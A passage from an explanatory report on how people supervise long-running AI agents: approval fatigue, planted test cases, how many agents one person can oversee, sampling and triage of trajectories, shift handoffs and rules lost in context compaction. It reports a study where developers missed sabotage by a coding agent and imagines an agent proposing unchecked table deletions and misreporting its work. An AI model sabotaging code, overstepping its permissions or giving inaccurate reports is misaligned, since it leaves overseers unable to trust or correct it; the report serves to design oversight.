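If 2% of the 20,000 steps in the database move required approval, the agent would make 400 requests, or about 53 per eight-hour shift. By the end of a shift, the supervisor would have passed the point at which Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands.

Vigilance experiments support reducing the number of harmless requests. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect fewer signals when events arrive more quickly, even if the share of signals among them stays the same. The high rejection rate for plans also suggests that people engage more with larger decisions. However, people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the rate doesn't measure how well they spot dangerous plans.

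Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The company could use software to limit the agent to what was approved. If the agent proposes deleting 12 leftover tables, an engineer could review them together and approve them by name, and the database could then block the agent from deleting any others.

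A reviewer can still miss one dangerous item in a long list. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists, as one kind of evidence that human approval works, whether reviewers can see the affected resource and the consequences. For each table, the engineer would need to see at least how many records it has, when it last changed and which programs still use it. The engineer could also mark the tables that look safe before seeing the agent's choices. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this method to stop people from anchoring on a machine's suggestion.

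### Planted test cases

Threat image projection, used in airport baggage screening, is a way to keep people alert and measure their performance during ordinary work. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, the system reveals that it was a test; otherwise, it reports the miss.

There are good reasons to expect planted failures to improve detection. People notice more signals when signals are more common, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who first train with frequent signals still do better when signals become rare. Feedback also reduced or removed the decline in detection in Mackworth's experiments. Planted failures might also counteract complacency by keeping the system from looking perfectly reliable, although Parasuraman and colleagues varied the system's actual reliability and did not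 test planted failures.

More frequent signals can also make people more likely to report signals that aren't there. In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of displays containing a target from 2% to 36%. As targets became more common, both correct detections and false alarms increased. For the database move, more false alarms would often be worth accepting in return for more detections, since a mistaken pause may delay the work by 15 minutes and a missed deletion could destroy customer records. But if supervisors paused the agent every few minutes, the move would not finish on time.

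*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes a similar test for people who approve agents' actions. Reviewers receive proposals that are wrong but harmless, and the software blocks these proposals before they take effect. Anthropic's study showed that such a test can reveal serious weaknesses, but it measured people's performance only once and didn't examine whether repeated tests improve it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving people who miss cases a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results for other purposes.

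A few cases provide little evidence about an individual. A supervisor who catches half of all dangerous commands has about a 19% chance of catching at least four out of five. Five cases in each of the eight shifts would give the company 40 results, enough for a useful estimate of how the group performs. If everyone had only a 50% chance of catching each case, the chance of the group catching at least 32 would be less than 1 in 10,000.

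Planted test cases should resemble the failures the company fears, such as a request to delete a table that is labelled "backup" but still receives new orders. They should appear only on the supervisor's screen, because the agent might act on a false command that entered its context. Supervisors must also treat every suspicious request as real until the system identifies it as a test, or they may dismiss a real deletion as another exercise.

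If supervisors miss many of the planted deletions, the company can't rely on their approval to prevent real ones. It would then be safer to remove the agent's permission to delete tables and have an engineer carry out any deletions the move requires.

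## How many agents one person can supervise

The supervisor of the database move looks after only one agent. If that agent can work for 40 minutes between checks, the supervisor has time for other agents, and a company that pays for night shifts will want to know how many. Robotics researchers faced the same question in the early 2000s and answered it with a short formula.

### The fan-out formula

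In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich consider a simple robot that travels in whatever direction a person sets until it reaches an obstacle. Its neglect time is how long it can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to bring it back up. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once.

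Each robot alternates between neglect and interaction, and it occupies the person only during the interaction. The fan-out is therefore the length of the whole cycle divided by the interaction time:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each agent works unattended for 40 minutes and then needs a five-minute check, one person can supervise nine agents (a fan-out of 40/5 + 1). While one agent works, the supervisor has time to check the other eight.

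Better robots can work alone for longer (a longer neglect time), but that doesn't always let one person supervise more of them (a higher fan-out). Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that works alone for longer but needs instructions in formal logic, which could take so long to write that the person ends up with less free time. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, likewise treat a person's free time as depending on both the robot's autonomy and the design of its interface.

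Neglect time is hard to measure when progress is misleading. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can approach its target quickly while heading into a dead end. The agent that swaps day and month in hour 6 of the database move would load records at full speed until hour 40, so a supervisor who judged it by the number of records copied would greatly overestimate its neglect time.

The number of agents one person can supervise also depends on which outcomes the company considers unacceptable. Forty minutes may be a reasonable neglect time if the worst likely outcome is a stalled job. If the agent can delete the only copy of a customer's record, its neglect time is no longer than it takes to run one command, and no schedule of checks is frequent enough. Removing the agent's permission to delete can lengthen its neglect time more than using a better model would.

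### Waiting, queues and lost context

The basic formula assumes that the supervisor attends to each agent as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a drone spends waiting, either because the operator is busy with another drone or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

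With five minutes of waiting per check, the fan-out in the example falls from 9 to 40/(5 + 5) + 1 = 5. The formula simplifies by counting waiting as time the supervisor spends, although a supervisor with a queue is busy helping another agent. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not a prediction.

Nine agents that each need five minutes in every 45 would fill the supervisor's time exactly if their requests arrived one after another. In practice, some requests coincide, so agents have to queue, and at other times no agent needs help. The table shows a standard queueing calculation in which agents work unattended for an average of 40 minutes and checks average five minutes, but both times vary at random.

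| Agents | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before a check |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 3 minutes |
| 7 | 69% | 6 minutes |
| 9 | 83% | 9 minutes |
| 12 | 95% | 18 minutes |

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, a supervisor reaches that level with about seven agents. The calculation also assumes that agents run into trouble independently. If a network fault stops nine agents at once and each needs five minutes of the supervisor's time, the last one waits 40 minutes for help.

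Each switch between agents also takes time, because the supervisor has to remember what the next agent is doing and why. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this time separately, because their software recorded when an operator turned to a drone but not when the operator understood its situation. If regaining context adds three minutes to each check, the fan-out falls to 40/8 + 1 = 6 without waiting and to about 4 with waiting. Olsen and Goodrich expect the effort per robot to rise as a person takes on more robots, because working memory is limited.

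A company can estimate this hidden time by working backwards from the number of agents a supervisor can handle, as Olsen and Wood did in *Fan-out* to calculate interaction effort. Suppose each agent runs unattended for 40 minutes, but a supervisor can keep only four working well. Each check then effectively takes 40/(4 − 1), or about 13 minutes, even if the supervisor types for only five.

### Evidence from drones and driverless cars

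Cummings and Mitchell tested their version of the formula on 12 people, nine of whom had piloting experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Unexpected events required them to change their plans seven times in one 30-minute session and 13 times in the other. Each group of three participants used different software. The simplest showed a table of times. The most automated armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

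Counting waiting time lowered the predicted capacity in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. Problems that the operators had overlooked accounted for 63% of waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. The most automated software reduced the workload, but its users still overlooked problems, and counting waiting time lowered their predicted capacity by 36%.

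One group had software that highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Its members became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones, and they could not effectively control even the four they had. Each group had only three people, so the comparison between types of software is weak. The result is still a useful warning for anyone who designs a dashboard for agents, since a supervisor could spend a shift rearranging tasks while an agent waits for an answer.

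Cummings and Mitchell summarise earlier simulations, which found that one operator could control from one to 12 aircraft. That range is too wide to offer much guidance for a new kind of work. The number depends heavily on how much the operator has to decide.

Driverless taxis provide some evidence from ordinary operations. When a car's software can't determine how to proceed, it can request help from a remote assistant. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, told CNBC in November 2023 that its cars received such help 2% to 4% of the time and that it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. By the basic formula, one assistant could serve 25 to 50 cars at that rate. Cruise assigned each assistant far fewer, which makes sense if requests coincide and a car blocks traffic while it waits. The figures are Cruise's own, and General Motors has since ended the service.

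One person can probably supervise fewer AI agents than a remote driving assistant can supervise cars. The driving assistant can often understand a problem from the car's cameras, but to answer an agent's question about 12 leftover tables, the supervisor may have to read through hours of the agent's earlier work. Both also rely on the machine to request help, and an agent that has misread its instructions may never do so.

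### People who run several AI agents

Software developers already supervise several agents at once. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users at Microsoft Research for *ParallelPilot*. Eight typically ran three sessions at a time, and most ran between two and four. One delegated small, separate problems to as many as 20 cloud sessions. All 14 said coordinating and monitoring the sessions took real effort.

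The developers' main difficulties resemble those of the drone operators. They were most likely to miss errors and requests for clarification, and sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for an answer. One developer returned to a session and could neither remember nor find the instructions they had given it. Eleven of the 14 developers divided the work into separate pieces to keep agents from interfering with one another. One who let the agents' work overlap found that reconciling their changes took longer than doing the tasks in sequence.

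Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that plans the work, summarises each session and highlights agents that need attention. In a test, each of 16 developers had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with the dashboard and 20 minutes for another six without it. With the dashboard, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and the developers completed 63% more tasks per minute. However, they reported no significant improvement in their control over the agents or in their success at redirecting them.

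The test didn't require anyone to review the code, so it provides no evidence that the developers could supervise the additional agents safely. The team that built the tool ran it on the company's own staff, for only 20 minutes per condition. Even so, the developers could open more sessions but ran only about three agents at their peak, well below the nine in the worked example.

Longer exposure to this kind of work appears to be tiring. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 US workers for Boston Consulting Group (*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, 2026). *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (Axios, 2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI had experienced the mental fatigue that the researchers call brain fry, and that people who used multiple tools or oversaw multiple agents were most at risk. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that work requiring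 close oversight of AI was associated with 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload.

iHeart's *Study Warns Overusing AI Can Give Workers 'Brain Fry'* (2026) reports increases of 11% in minor errors and 39% in major ones, which are the findings that matter most for a supervisor. Workers also reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools and much lower productivity with four or more. These results don't establish a limit of three agents, because someone can run ten agents in one tool. The survey relies on workers' own reports and can't show that oversight caused the fatigue, since people with demanding jobs may use more AI.

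The number of agents one person can supervise also depends on how often the agents need help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that over half of its researchers' successful tasks in the preceding six months that were equivalent to four to eight hours of human work involved at least one human intervention. At four times human speed, an agent would finish a six-hour task in 90 minutes, and one intervention halfway through would leave two unattended periods of 45 minutes. This is close to the 40 minutes in the worked example, but OpenAI doesn't report how long the interventions took or how many the typical task needed. The figure also excludes failed tasks, including any that failed because nobody intervened.

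We can roughly estimate the workload of supervising the database move from the earlier figures. A five-minute check of the five vital signs every half-hour would take 80 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Two or three false alarms at 15 minutes each would add 30 to 45 minutes. One move therefore needs about two hours of attention per shift, and three would take up 69% to 78% of a supervisor's shift. Supervising two would leave time to handle a real problem, provided that the moves don't share a server whose failure would stop both.

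### When nobody reads most of the work

Some companies now run far more agents than this kind of supervision allows. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked less total time than people. The figure includes overnight work, so it doesn't mean that each researcher watches three agents at once. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

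A company running 30,000 agents at once would need 6,000 supervisors on duty if each person supervised five agents. With 20 supervisors, each would be responsible for 1,500 agents and would need 125 hours of uninterrupted work to give every agent one five-minute check. An agent could therefore start and finish a 60-hour task without being checked.

A person cannot read code as fast as even one agent writes it. Long and colleagues cite estimates that a coding agent writes 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code per minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, a reviewer could read between a tenth and three-tenths of one agent's output as it appeared. Foster therefore describes overseeing agents as a problem of allocating attention, and no longer one of giving commands.

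Reviewers can read a small random sample of trajectories. If they read 300 and find nothing wrong, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all trajectories are bad.

If 1% of 30,000 trajectories are bad, that is still 300 bad trajectories. Sampling is also a poor way to find rare cases. If 10 of the 30,000 are bad, a sample of 300 has only about a 10% chance of including any. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read about 7,800. At 15 minutes each, that would take nearly 2,000 hours.

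These figures hold only if reviewers recognise misconduct when they read it. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. When a monitor warned them explicitly, 56% still accepted the malicious code. If reviewers recognised only 44% of bad trajectories, finding none in a sample of 300 would still be consistent with a rate of up to 2.3%, or nearly 700 bad trajectories.

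Triage directs people to the cases that seem most urgent or dangerous. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) warns that an operator who fails to attend to high-priority tasks in time can cause a catastrophe, and proposes that software help direct the operator's attention. A monitor can rank agents' trajectories so that people read the most suspicious ones. If the ranking is good, they will find far more misconduct per hour than they would in a random sample.

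The choice of signals determines what triage can find. The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed usually intervened after one of four signals: a finished task, a request for clarification, an error or an unexpected delay. These signals help keep work moving, but an agent that confidently converts dates the wrong way produces none of them until it finishes. A company that wants to prevent harm also has to rank agents by the damage they could do, and first check those with access to live customer records.

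Triage alone provides no assurance about the trajectories nobody opens. If the monitor misses a type of misconduct, every such case stays at the bottom of the list, and the reviewers' high success rate near the top may give false comfort. To check for this, the company can read a random sample of the trajectories the monitor did not flag. Rare misses will still be hard to detect, for the reasons above, so the company should also add records of known misconduct and count how many the monitor ranks highly. This measures performance only on the kinds of misconduct someone thought to include.

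Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities written after an international meeting in Singapore, report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI. They warn that people may struggle to understand and verify the resulting system of oversight, and call for research on how they can do so. With 30,000 agents, the 20 supervisors would spend most of their time judging whether the AI monitors work.

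Sampling and triaging agents' work after the fact is suitable only when mistakes can be repaired. A company still needs to block deletions or approve them in advance, however many agents it runs.

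## Shift handoffs between human supervisors

If a supervisor of the database move doesn't pass on what they learned about the run, that knowledge leaves with them at the end of the shift. The supervisor who starts the last shift, at hour 56, knows about the earlier work only from logs, notes and whatever a colleague remembers to mention.

### What a handoff has to transfer

The incoming supervisor needs enough situation awareness to take over. If the agent is copying records, for example, they should know how many it has copied, whether the current delay is normal for the hour, and how far the work should get by the end of the shift. The outgoing supervisor must also pass on any unresolved doubts, which may not appear in any log, and both must know exactly when the incoming supervisor becomes responsible.

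Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, draw on research in space shuttle mission control to list the problems that poor handoffs can cause. The incoming controller may misunderstand the system, miss important events or fail to anticipate the next ones. They may drop work in progress, repeat it, or change goals and plans without good reason. In the database move, a new supervisor who doesn't know why loading is on hold might tell the agent to resume.

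In 1995, surgeons in Tampa, Florida, amputated the wrong leg of a patient named Willie King after a clerk entered the wrong leg for the operation. According to Patterson and colleagues, one contributing factor was that the surgery pool nurse did not mention the mistake when handing off to the surgery shift nurse. The record showed only the wrong entry, so the correction depended on one person telling another.

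A handoff can also expose mistakes, because the incoming person sees the situation afresh. This may have happened at Three Mile Island when the supervisor for the next shift arrived. In 16 handoffs at NASA, incoming staff asked 75 questions, eight of which tested whether a colleague was right, such as "Do you know that for sure?"

### Strategies from mission control, power plants and dispatch centres

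Patterson and colleagues looked for 21 handoff strategies in four workplaces: NASA's mission control in Texas, two Canadian nuclear plants, a US railroad dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They used notes they had taken during 422 hours of observation for other studies. The table groups the strategies by purpose.

| Purpose | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Make the briefing more effective | 1. Talk face to face, with questions<br>2. Hear from other colleagues too<br>3. Limit interruptions<br>4. Let both people raise topics<br>5. Postpone other actions until the briefing ends<br>6. Explain the outgoing team's view of changes to plans and of fallback plans<br>7. Have the incoming person repeat information back |
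| Make it both quicker and more effective | 8. Write a summary beforehand<br>9. Have the incoming person check the current state<br>10. Cover topics in the same order every time<br>11. Have the incoming person read recent history<br>12. Have them review automatic records of changes in sensor readings<br>13. Have on-call staff check the system at intervals<br>14. Have someone who knows the previous shift's work give the briefing |
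| Give access to information | 15. Give the incoming person first access to current information<br>16. Pass on paperwork with handwritten notes |
| Coordinate with others | 17. Transfer responsibility unambiguously<br>18. Let everyone see who is responsible for what |
| Catch and correct errors | 19. Let colleagues overhear the briefing<br>20. Have the outgoing person watch the incoming person's first work |
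| Protect critical moments | 21. Delay the transfer while the process is unstable |

The researchers saw staff use 19 of the 21 strategies. The two they never saw were repeating information back during a handoff (strategy 7) and covering topics in a fixed order (strategy 10). The list describes what experienced workplaces do, and the researchers didn't test whether any strategy reduced errors.

Some of the habits take almost no effort. Nuclear operators "walk the board", checking the control panel's displays and alarms for themselves, and read recent log entries. Ambulance dispatchers take over by sitting down at the desk and plugging in their headphones, and one said it was "almost insulting" to plug in before a colleague had finished. For the database move, the equivalent of plugging in could be taking control of the button that pauses the agent. Whoever controls the button would be in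 charge and receive the monitor's alarms.

Ambulance dispatchers can see where the ambulances are on a map, so at handoff they usually skip the locations and mention what the map gets wrong or leaves out, such as a faulty position signal or a broken stretcher. Supervisors of the database move can likewise rely on the display of the five vital signs for most of the figures and spend the briefing on what it doesn't show.

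At NASA, outgoing controllers also explained how they thought the team should respond if plans changed. One told his successor that he believed a power unit with a hydraulic leak should stay off during re-entry, so the successor could defend that position if others reopened the question. In the database move, an incoming supervisor who has heard only that an engineer refused a deletion may approve it when the agent proposes it again with a new argument. If they also know why the engineer refused, they can judge whether the new argument addresses that reason.

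Other strategies take more staff time. NASA scheduled an hour in which both controllers worked side by side, so the outgoing one could correct misunderstandings. With seven handoffs, the same overlap would add seven hours of paid time to the database move. In one exceptional case, controllers delayed a handoff by several hours because they had not finished diagnosing a fault. A supervisor who stays late will be more tired, so the company should reserve such delays for problems that would be hard to explain to the incoming supervisor.

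### The I-PASS trial and its replications

Hospitals have studied more rigorously how better handoffs affect errors. The best-known programme is I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor repeats the main points back. I-PASS therefore relies on both strategies that Patterson and colleagues never saw in use.

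Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested I-PASS among trainee doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). At each hospital, they measured errors for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and measured errors again during the same six calendar months a year later. Besides the checklist, the programme included a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play, an online course, feedback from senior doctors and a publicity campaign.

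Nurses searched the records for possible errors, and two doctors classified each case without knowing whether it came from before or after the change. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Preventable harm from care | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
| Unpreventable harm from care | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |

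Handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient, although doctors passed on more of the information that the programme asked for.

The study had no comparison group, so something other than the programme may have reduced the errors. The researchers tried to guard against this by introducing the programme in three waves and comparing the same seasons before and after. They also point out that unpreventable harm, which better handoffs shouldn't affect, hardly changed. But the nurses who gathered the cases knew whether they were working in the period before or after the change, and the two doctors agreed on only about 70% of classifications before discussing them.

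Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. One hospital had an unusually large fall, from 54.0 to 29.8 errors per 100 admissions. Without that hospital, the overall reduction drops from 23% to about 17%. Medication errors, which made up almost half of all errors at the start, didn't change significantly.

*Implementing a program to improve handoffs and reduce adverse events* (Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues, 2020) reports a later trial with a stronger design, which introduced a Spanish version of I-PASS in six children's intensive care units in Argentina. The units switched to the new method at different times in a random order (a stepped-wedge design), so those that hadn't switched yet showed what would have happened without the change.

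Handoffs again became more complete without taking longer, but Jorro-Barón and colleagues counted 60.4 preventable harmful events per 1,000 patient-days both before and after the switch. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 26% reduction to a 34% increase, so a moderate benefit is possible, but the result is hard to reconcile with the 30% reduction in North America. Differences between intensive care and ordinary wards may explain some of the gap.

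Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found a similar pattern in 705 handoffs. Eight of nine measures of handoff quality were still better 18 months later, but rates of readmission and several complications did not change significantly. By contrast, *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* cites recent studies in a range of settings that found lasting improvements in patient safety.

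A standard format therefore reliably improves what people pass on, but its effect on harm is less certain. If a company gives its supervisors a handoff form, fully completed forms don't show that the supervisors make fewer mistakes. The form alone also may not achieve what I-PASS did, because the I-PASS trials tested a form together with training.

### Handoffs in cyber incident teams

Teams that respond to cyberattacks do work closer to supervising an agent. They read logs, have to infer their opponents' aims, and may spend weeks on one incident. For *Passing the Baton*, Kent, Tuptuk and Becker (2026) interviewed six members of such teams in the UK, Morocco, the Netherlands and Saudi Arabia about handoffs, and identified 11 themes.

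The first theme was signposting, where the handoff note points to details kept elsewhere. Several teams keep the technical details in a ticket, a shared record of one incident that colleagues can add to. Participants also valued notes that explained the reasons for a decision, such as why an analyst had dismissed an alarm as false, and they wanted short forms. They said their procedures had changed as their teams gained experience. Practices that suited one organisation didn't always suit another.

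Training was mostly informal. New analysts learned by watching senior colleagues, so notes varied from person to person. One participant described newcomers who wrote down everything and others who left out anything they thought uninteresting.

The participants' difficulties fell into four themes:

- **Missing or outdated information.** Something written at 9:00 might have changed by 9:30, and tired analysts rushed their notes at the end of a 12-hour shift.
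- **Long incidents.** After three days and three nights, a newcomer might have to read six earlier notes to understand the situation, and people began to ignore the older ones.
- **Remote work.** One participant would have preferred to talk, but at 7 a.m., with people asleep at home, "whispering isn't great".
- **Technical problems.** Some software had no good place to record reasoning, and some analysts inherited tasks that they didn't have permission to carry out.

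The database move would have the same problem with long incidents. At hour 56, the incoming supervisor would receive the latest note and have six older ones to read. If each supervisor instead copies the important points from the previous note, warnings can disappear along the way. Suppose the agent has permission to skip a failing address test in hour 18, and each later handoff has a 90% chance of passing on this fact. After the five remaining handoffs, the chance that the last supervisor knows about it is

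0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

One participant proposed an entry that stays in every new note until somebody removes it. The skipped test would then remain visible until someone fixed the fault and reran the test. Teams can also write the note during the shift, as one participant's team already does, instead of relying on a tired person's memory at the end.

The incoming supervisor can easily check their permissions before the outgoing one leaves by logging in, opening the logs and confirming that the pause button works from their account.

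Kent and colleagues also showed the participants drafts of a checklist for confirming that a briefing had covered everything and a template that could serve as the handoff itself. Five of the six preferred the template. The sixth, the only one who worked in an organisation's internal team, chose the checklist because the team's tickets already held most of the information. Nobody tested either form in a real handoff, and six volunteers can't represent the profession. In the database move, the logs hold most of the detail, as the tickets did for the sixth participant, which is a good reason to keep the template short.

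### Combining the supervisor's report with the logs

A handoff note can draw on what the outgoing supervisor remembers and what the system has recorded. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human–AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of combining the two. Thirteen students each played a ten-minute game set in a simplified hospital, where they had to fetch items and carry messages for five patients. A memory task interrupted them halfway through. They couldn't finish in time, and then had five minutes to write a report for a successor.

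The game logged movements and deliveries but not conversations, so only the players knew what the patients had asked for. The researchers' program combines the log and the report in four steps:

1. It turns both into simple statements, such as "Lily is in Room 1".
2. It matches statements about the same person or object, and marks each as confirmed by both sources, present in only one, or in conflict.
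3. It removes statements that later events have overtaken. For example, "Lily needs medicine" disappears once the log shows that she received it.
4. A language model writes a new report from the remaining statements.

The researchers knew the true state of each game, so they could estimate how much searching a report would save a successor and how much effort its false statements would waste. With GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, the median combined report saved 549 units of effort, compared with 159 for the players' own reports. It also saved significantly more than a report based on the log alone.

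False statements caused a median loss of 136 units in the players' reports and 46 in the combined ones. The median was zero for reports written from the log alone, because most errors came from the players' memories. When the researchers simply gave the same model both sources and asked for a report, that report saved about as much effort as the four-step program, but its false statements caused a loss of 180 units.

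Whether combining the sources is worthwhile therefore depends on how harmful false statements are. The researchers' overall index weights a false statement three times as heavily as a missing one. Reports from the log alone had a median penalty of 275 units, compared with 370 for the combined reports. The researchers treat this index as descriptive because they chose the weight themselves.

The advantage over a direct request also disappeared with a stronger model. Giving GPT-5.6-terra both sources in a single prompt saved more effort than any other method, and the resulting false statements did no more harm than those of the four-step program. A company with access to a current model may not need the extra steps for accuracy, but they still let a supervisor look up where each statement came from and which ones conflict.

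Bishop and colleagues measured what the reports contained. Nobody continued the game from these reports, so the study doesn't show whether a successor would have worked faster or made fewer mistakes. The scores gave no credit for advice and warnings, which made up 35% of the average player's report. A supervisor's warning that the agent tends to call tasks finished too early would have scored nothing, although it might be the most useful sentence in the handoff note.

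In the database move, the agent's own reports are a third source. If the supervisor copies "12 tables are abandoned" from a progress report into the handoff note, the next supervisor may assume that a person checked the claim. The note should therefore show where each statement came from.

### A handoff note for hour 24

The third handoff, from the night supervisor to the day supervisor, is at 08:00 on Tuesday. The note below uses invented figures for readings taken at 07:30. "Measured" means the figure comes from a source outside the agent.

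| Topic | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Old records | The audit log shows no changed or deleted customer records. | Measured |
| Progress | The new database holds 4.7 million of 10 million records. Customers' changes reach it within a minute. | Measured |
| Accuracy | In 4 of 300 sampled records (1.3%), the day and month of birth have changed places. We stop loading at 2%. | Measured |
| | The four dates differ only in how the databases display them. | Reported by the agent |
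| | I doubt this. The conversion rule is probably wrong, which would affect about 60,000 records so far. | Judgement |
| Network | The server has contacted only approved destinations. Billing data are complete only up to 03:00. | Measured |
| Disk space | The old database has 31% free, down from 38% eight hours ago. | Measured |
| | Twelve tables are abandoned copies, and deleting them would free space. | Reported by the agent |
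| | They may still be in use. Nobody has checked. | Judgement |
| Tests | 41 of 42 pass. The agent has skipped the address test since 02:10, with my permission until 12:00 today. | Measured |
| Expected course | Copying should finish at about 10:00 on Wednesday. Free disk space will reach our 15% limit at about 02:00 that day. | Judgement |
| Next steps | Ask an engineer to read the date rule this morning, and stop loading if it is wrong. Add storage today. Refuse any deletion of the 12 tables until an engineer has checked them. | Judgement |

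Both supervisors sign below the table and write down the time at which the day supervisor takes control of the pause button.

The most useful handoff entries combine figures with a judgement. A disk with 31% free looks healthy at 08:00, but at the current rate it will run short of space in the middle of the second night. If the day supervisor adds storage while engineers are at work, the agent will have less reason to propose deleting tables at 2 a.m. The accuracy reading is also below its limit, so a supervisor looking only at the display would see no reason to stop. The day supervisor should worry about the pattern in the four dates, which the night supervisor has already noticed.

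The day supervisor can repeat most of the measurements in a few minutes and should do so before the night supervisor leaves. An engineer needs to check the claim about the tables, because the agent's answers aren't independent evidence and compaction may have removed the details of the night's work from its context.

### Work that continues during the briefing

At five to six steps a minute, an AI agent completes about 80 steps during a 15-minute handoff briefing, while neither supervisor is watching closely. Trains also keep moving while dispatchers talk, but their routes are mostly known in advance. The agent's next steps are less predictable, so the situation can change in ways that neither supervisor expects.

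The company could pause the agent for every briefing. Seven pauses of 15 minutes would add an hour and 45 minutes, or about 3%, to the run. Pausing the agent doesn't have to stop the copying, because programs it has already started can keep running while it makes no new decisions.

A simpler rule is to pause the agent whenever its next steps could cause damage the company can't repair or a high-priority alarm is still open. At hour 24, loading can continue during the briefing. The agent may add almost 700 more wrong dates in 15 minutes, but the originals are safe in the old database and an engineer can convert them again. If the agent had asked to delete the 12 tables, the supervisors would need to pause it and settle the request before responsibility changed hands.

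If the agent keeps working during the briefing, someone must remain responsible for it. The outgoing supervisor should answer alarms and requests until the agreed moment of transfer. The harness can hold non-urgent requests until after the transfer. The handoff note should give the number of the last step it covers, so the incoming supervisor can begin by reading a list of everything the agent has done since.

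None of the studies described here tested handoffs between supervisors of AI agents. They involved spacecraft, reactors, hospital patients, cyberattacks and a computer game. A company could test these handoffs directly by saving the state of a practice run at hour 24 and giving it to several supervisors who have never seen the run. Half would receive the marked note and half an ordinary summary. The company could then count how many in each group investigate the date rule, add storage before the night and refuse to delete the 12 tables.

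## What the agent itself forgets or passes on

Supervisors of the database move change seven times, but the text the agent works from may change far more often. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long agent task to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. A new shift begins whenever the harness compacts the agent's context, starts a fresh session from notes, passes work to another agent or switches to another model. Each time, the model continues from the text it receives and may have no way to notice that an instruction is missing.

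### How compaction works

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied compaction in OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents. It has four steps:

1. After each turn, the harness compares the length of the context with a limit. Most harnesses set the limit at 90% to 95% of the context window.
2. When the context reaches the limit, the harness asks the model to summarise its work so far.
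3. The harness starts a new context with the summary, an instruction to continue and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions.
4. The model carries on from there.

The agent can reread the records it copied, the programs it wrote and the notes it saved, because they stay on disk. After compaction, a rule that a supervisor typed into the conversation stays in the context only if the summary restates it. The harness can log the text before and after compaction so that a supervisor or monitor can compare the two versions, but the model receives only the shorter one.

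Some harnesses save space by replacing old tool results with a placeholder. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this method solved as many programming tasks as summaries did, at lower cost, and suggests that rules disappear because the model rewrites the text, not because the text gets shorter. The evidence for this explanation is weak because, as Salle and colleagues point out, both methods in the programming study kept the original task instructions, so neither could lose them. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also tested a method that keeps only the five most recent turns, unchanged, and it lost almost every rule they had placed at the start of a conversation. Both rewriting and cutting can remove a rule, so the harness has to preserve the rule's original wording.

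### What summaries leave out

When OpenAI trained a model to remember its instructions better on long runs, the model also stayed aligned for longer. The company gave no figures and didn't say how much of the earlier forgetting came from compaction.

Salle and colleagues measured the effect of compaction by having agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist, but the first summary still left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule rarely comes back.

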